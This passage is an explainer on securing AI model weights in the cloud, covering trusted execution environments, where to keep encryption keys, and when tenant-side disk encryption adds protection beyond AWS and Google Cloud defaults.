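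A retired program creates a similar risk. If the owner replaces a TEE program because of a security flaw but forgets to remove the old version's access to the key service, an attacker could run the old version, exploit the flaw and decrypt the weights.

Even with confidential computing, leftover caches still need disk encryption or erasure. The owner can put the encrypted weight files on a volume encrypted with its own temporary key. Once the job ends and that key is gone, access to the key service is no longer enough to read the drive.

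Where the owner keeps the long-term key also matters:

- The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option. But an attacker who took over the owner's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights, and the provider itself could get around the rules.
- With a key service on the owner's own machines, an attacker can't simply edit the cloud provider's access rules. The owner has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network.
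- A key service inside the TEE keeps the key within the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but it is hard to build.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. That would work for a model that rarely restarts but would be awkward for a service that automatically adds servers when traffic rises.

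The paper sets out design principles but doesn't test a finished system. It also lists many ways a TEE could fail, including hardware flaws, physical attacks and compromised suppliers. Even so, a TEE is the only measure in the table that offers much protection against someone who controls the host while the model is running.

### Is tenant encryption redundant if the provider already encrypts?

In its article with an encryption script, AWS notes that NVMe instance storage is encrypted by default and that the article "doesn't apply to your situation" if you use this storage.

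Suppose a team rents an AWS instance, runs one model and then terminates the instance. AWS's hardware encrypts the local NVMe drives and should destroy the keys at termination, which would prevent both the next tenant and a laboratory examining the drives from recovering the weights. The team's own encryption would help only if AWS failed to destroy a key.

Encrypting the weights with its own key helps a company much more when it keeps the instance for another job. The provider's key lasts as long as the instance does, and the provider's hardware decrypts the drive for every job. The company needs a key it controls to make the first job's weights unreadable before the second job starts.

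Tenant encryption also protects some copies that the provider makes. When Google moves a running virtual machine to another server, or saves its local data after it stops, the copied weights remain encrypted under the tenant's key. Suspending the machine weakens this protection because Google also saves the contents of memory, which include the key.

The ephemeral mode in Google Cloud's *Google Kubernetes Engine v1 API* provides a temporary key without requiring the customer to run encryption software. But it applies to the whole node, so it doesn't separate one job from the next.

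Tenant encryption is most worthwhile on bare-metal GPU clouds, where the provider may not encrypt local drives or may describe its cleaning only vaguely. It uses some processor time and can fail, for example if a script saves the key on the boot drive. These drawbacks are minor compared with the protection it gives secret weights on a node that several teams share, or one from a provider that can't explain how it erases its drives.
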